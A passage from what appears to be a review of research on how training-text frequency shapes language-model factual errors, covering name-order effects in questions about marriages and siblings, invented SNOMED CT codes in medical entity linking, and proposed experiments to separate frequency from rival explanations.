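The gap shrinks as the second name becomes more common. When both spouses had more than 100,000 mentions, the two orders gave 66.6% and 67.3%, which did not differ significantly. A second set of marriages, recorded with the less famous spouse first, showed the same preference for starting with the more famous spouse. Siblings and twin towns showed it too, but for shared borders the differences were small and often not significant. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also showed the preference, although nobody knows how much of Dolma is in their training text.

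Missing knowledge can't fully explain this, because the model accepted the fact in one direction. He and colleagues suggest that writers tend to make the famous person the subject of a sentence, so the model has seen the fact mostly in that form. If so, the error depends on how often a phrasing occurs as well as how often each name does. That would also explain why there is no gap when both people are famous, since writers have reason to start with either.

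The researchers describe testing only true facts, so a model that tended to say yes whenever a question began with a famous name would give the same results without recognising the facts any better. Asking about false marriages in both orders would show whether the model has this bias. If it also accepted more false marriages when the famous name came first, the bias would explain at least part of the effect.

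### Invented medical codes

The clearest result against a simple frequency account comes from *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026). The study tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could label the medical terms in 68 hospital discharge summaries with codes from SNOMED CT, a standard catalogue that gives each medical concept a number. Without a lookup tool, between 11% and 19% of the codes the models gave did not exist in the catalogue's current American edition.

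The models invented codes only slightly more often for rare concepts than for common ones. The correlation between a concept's frequency and its share of invented codes was −.039, which is statistically significant but accounts for only about 0.15% of the variation. How often a term's exact wording occurred made no significant difference, so the models did no worse with one-off abbreviations and misspellings.

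Born and colleagues measured frequency in 100,000 discharge summaries, not in the models' training text. A condition may be common in hospital notes but rare on the web, or the reverse. Counting mentions of a condition may also be the wrong measure. To give the right code, a model must have seen it next to the condition's name, and even a very common condition might rarely appear beside its code. Accuracy could therefore depend on how often the two appear together, even if it doesn't depend on how often the condition is mentioned.

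The study also counts invented codes, while most of the seven predictions describe a different type of error. A model that guesses from frequency should give a real code that it has seen often but that is wrong for the condition. Such errors were common. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told which terms to label, it gave the right code 45% of the time, and only about 14% of its codes did not exist. To test a frequency account, a researcher would need to check whether the real but wrong codes are more common in training text than the right ones.

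Some of the invented codes fit a frequency account better than the correlation suggests. They include codes that were once valid and codes from other editions of the catalogue, such as the British one. Giving an outdated code is like naming a former prime minister as the current one. The models could have learned these codes from older or foreign documents, though nobody has counted the documents to check.

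### Telling frequency from its rivals

Most wrong answers have several possible explanations, and a bias towards famous names isn't enough to choose between them. The table shows what each alternative to guessing from frequency predicts, and what evidence would favour the frequency explanation instead.

| Rival explanation | What it predicts | What would favour frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The errors scatter, whichever wrong options are on offer | A wrong option attracts more errors when a more frequent one replaces it |
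| Question wording | The favoured answer changes when the question is reworded | The model leans towards the same answer in every wording |
| Answer order | The error follows a position, such as the first option | The model picks the same name when the order is reversed |

Missing knowledge only partly competes with frequency as an explanation, because a model that lacks a fact still has to answer, and frequency may decide which wrong answer it gives. The two explanations differ on whether supplying the missing fact would remove the error. Abdallah and colleagues argued that it wouldn't, because about 29% of errors in the trap version were on questions the same model got right in the reverse version. But a model guessing at random among four options would get 25% of those questions right, so this figure is close to what missing knowledge predicts. Asking for each fact separately is a stronger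 method. Hu and colleagues did this for competing associations about scientists, and also wrote 1,500 similar questions about athletes, musicians and buildings.

Wording can matter more than frequency. In the study by He and colleagues, OLMo2-32B recognised 17.6% of twin towns when asked a question and 37.2% when given a statement to judge, with the much more famous town first in both cases. Putting the famous town first rather than second raised recognition by only 7 to 10 points, but it did so in both wordings, which wording alone wouldn't predict. For marriages, the order of the names mattered far more than the choice between a question and a statement.

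Order is harder to rule out there because the famous name's position and its role in the sentence change together. Diego comes first and is the subject in "Does Diego Maradona have a sibling named Raul?", while Raul is both in "Is Raul Maradona a sibling of Diego?" A question such as "Among Raul Maradona's siblings, does Diego Maradona appear?" separates the two by putting Raul first but making Diego the subject. If the advantage followed the subject rather than the first name, position alone couldn't explain it. In the multiple-choice tests, Abdallah and colleagues randomised the order of the options, so a preference for option A would lower accuracy without favouring famous names.

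The most decisive test would train a model on each of several versions of the training text, keeping the number of statements of the right fact constant while varying how often a wrong candidate appears. If the errors come from frequency, the model should give the wrong candidate more often as its count rises, whereas if they come from missing knowledge, the rate should be the same in every version. The Persian experiment changed the text in this way but recorded only how often the model was right. Tong and colleagues measured shifts in preference between invented people, not wrong answers to factual questions.
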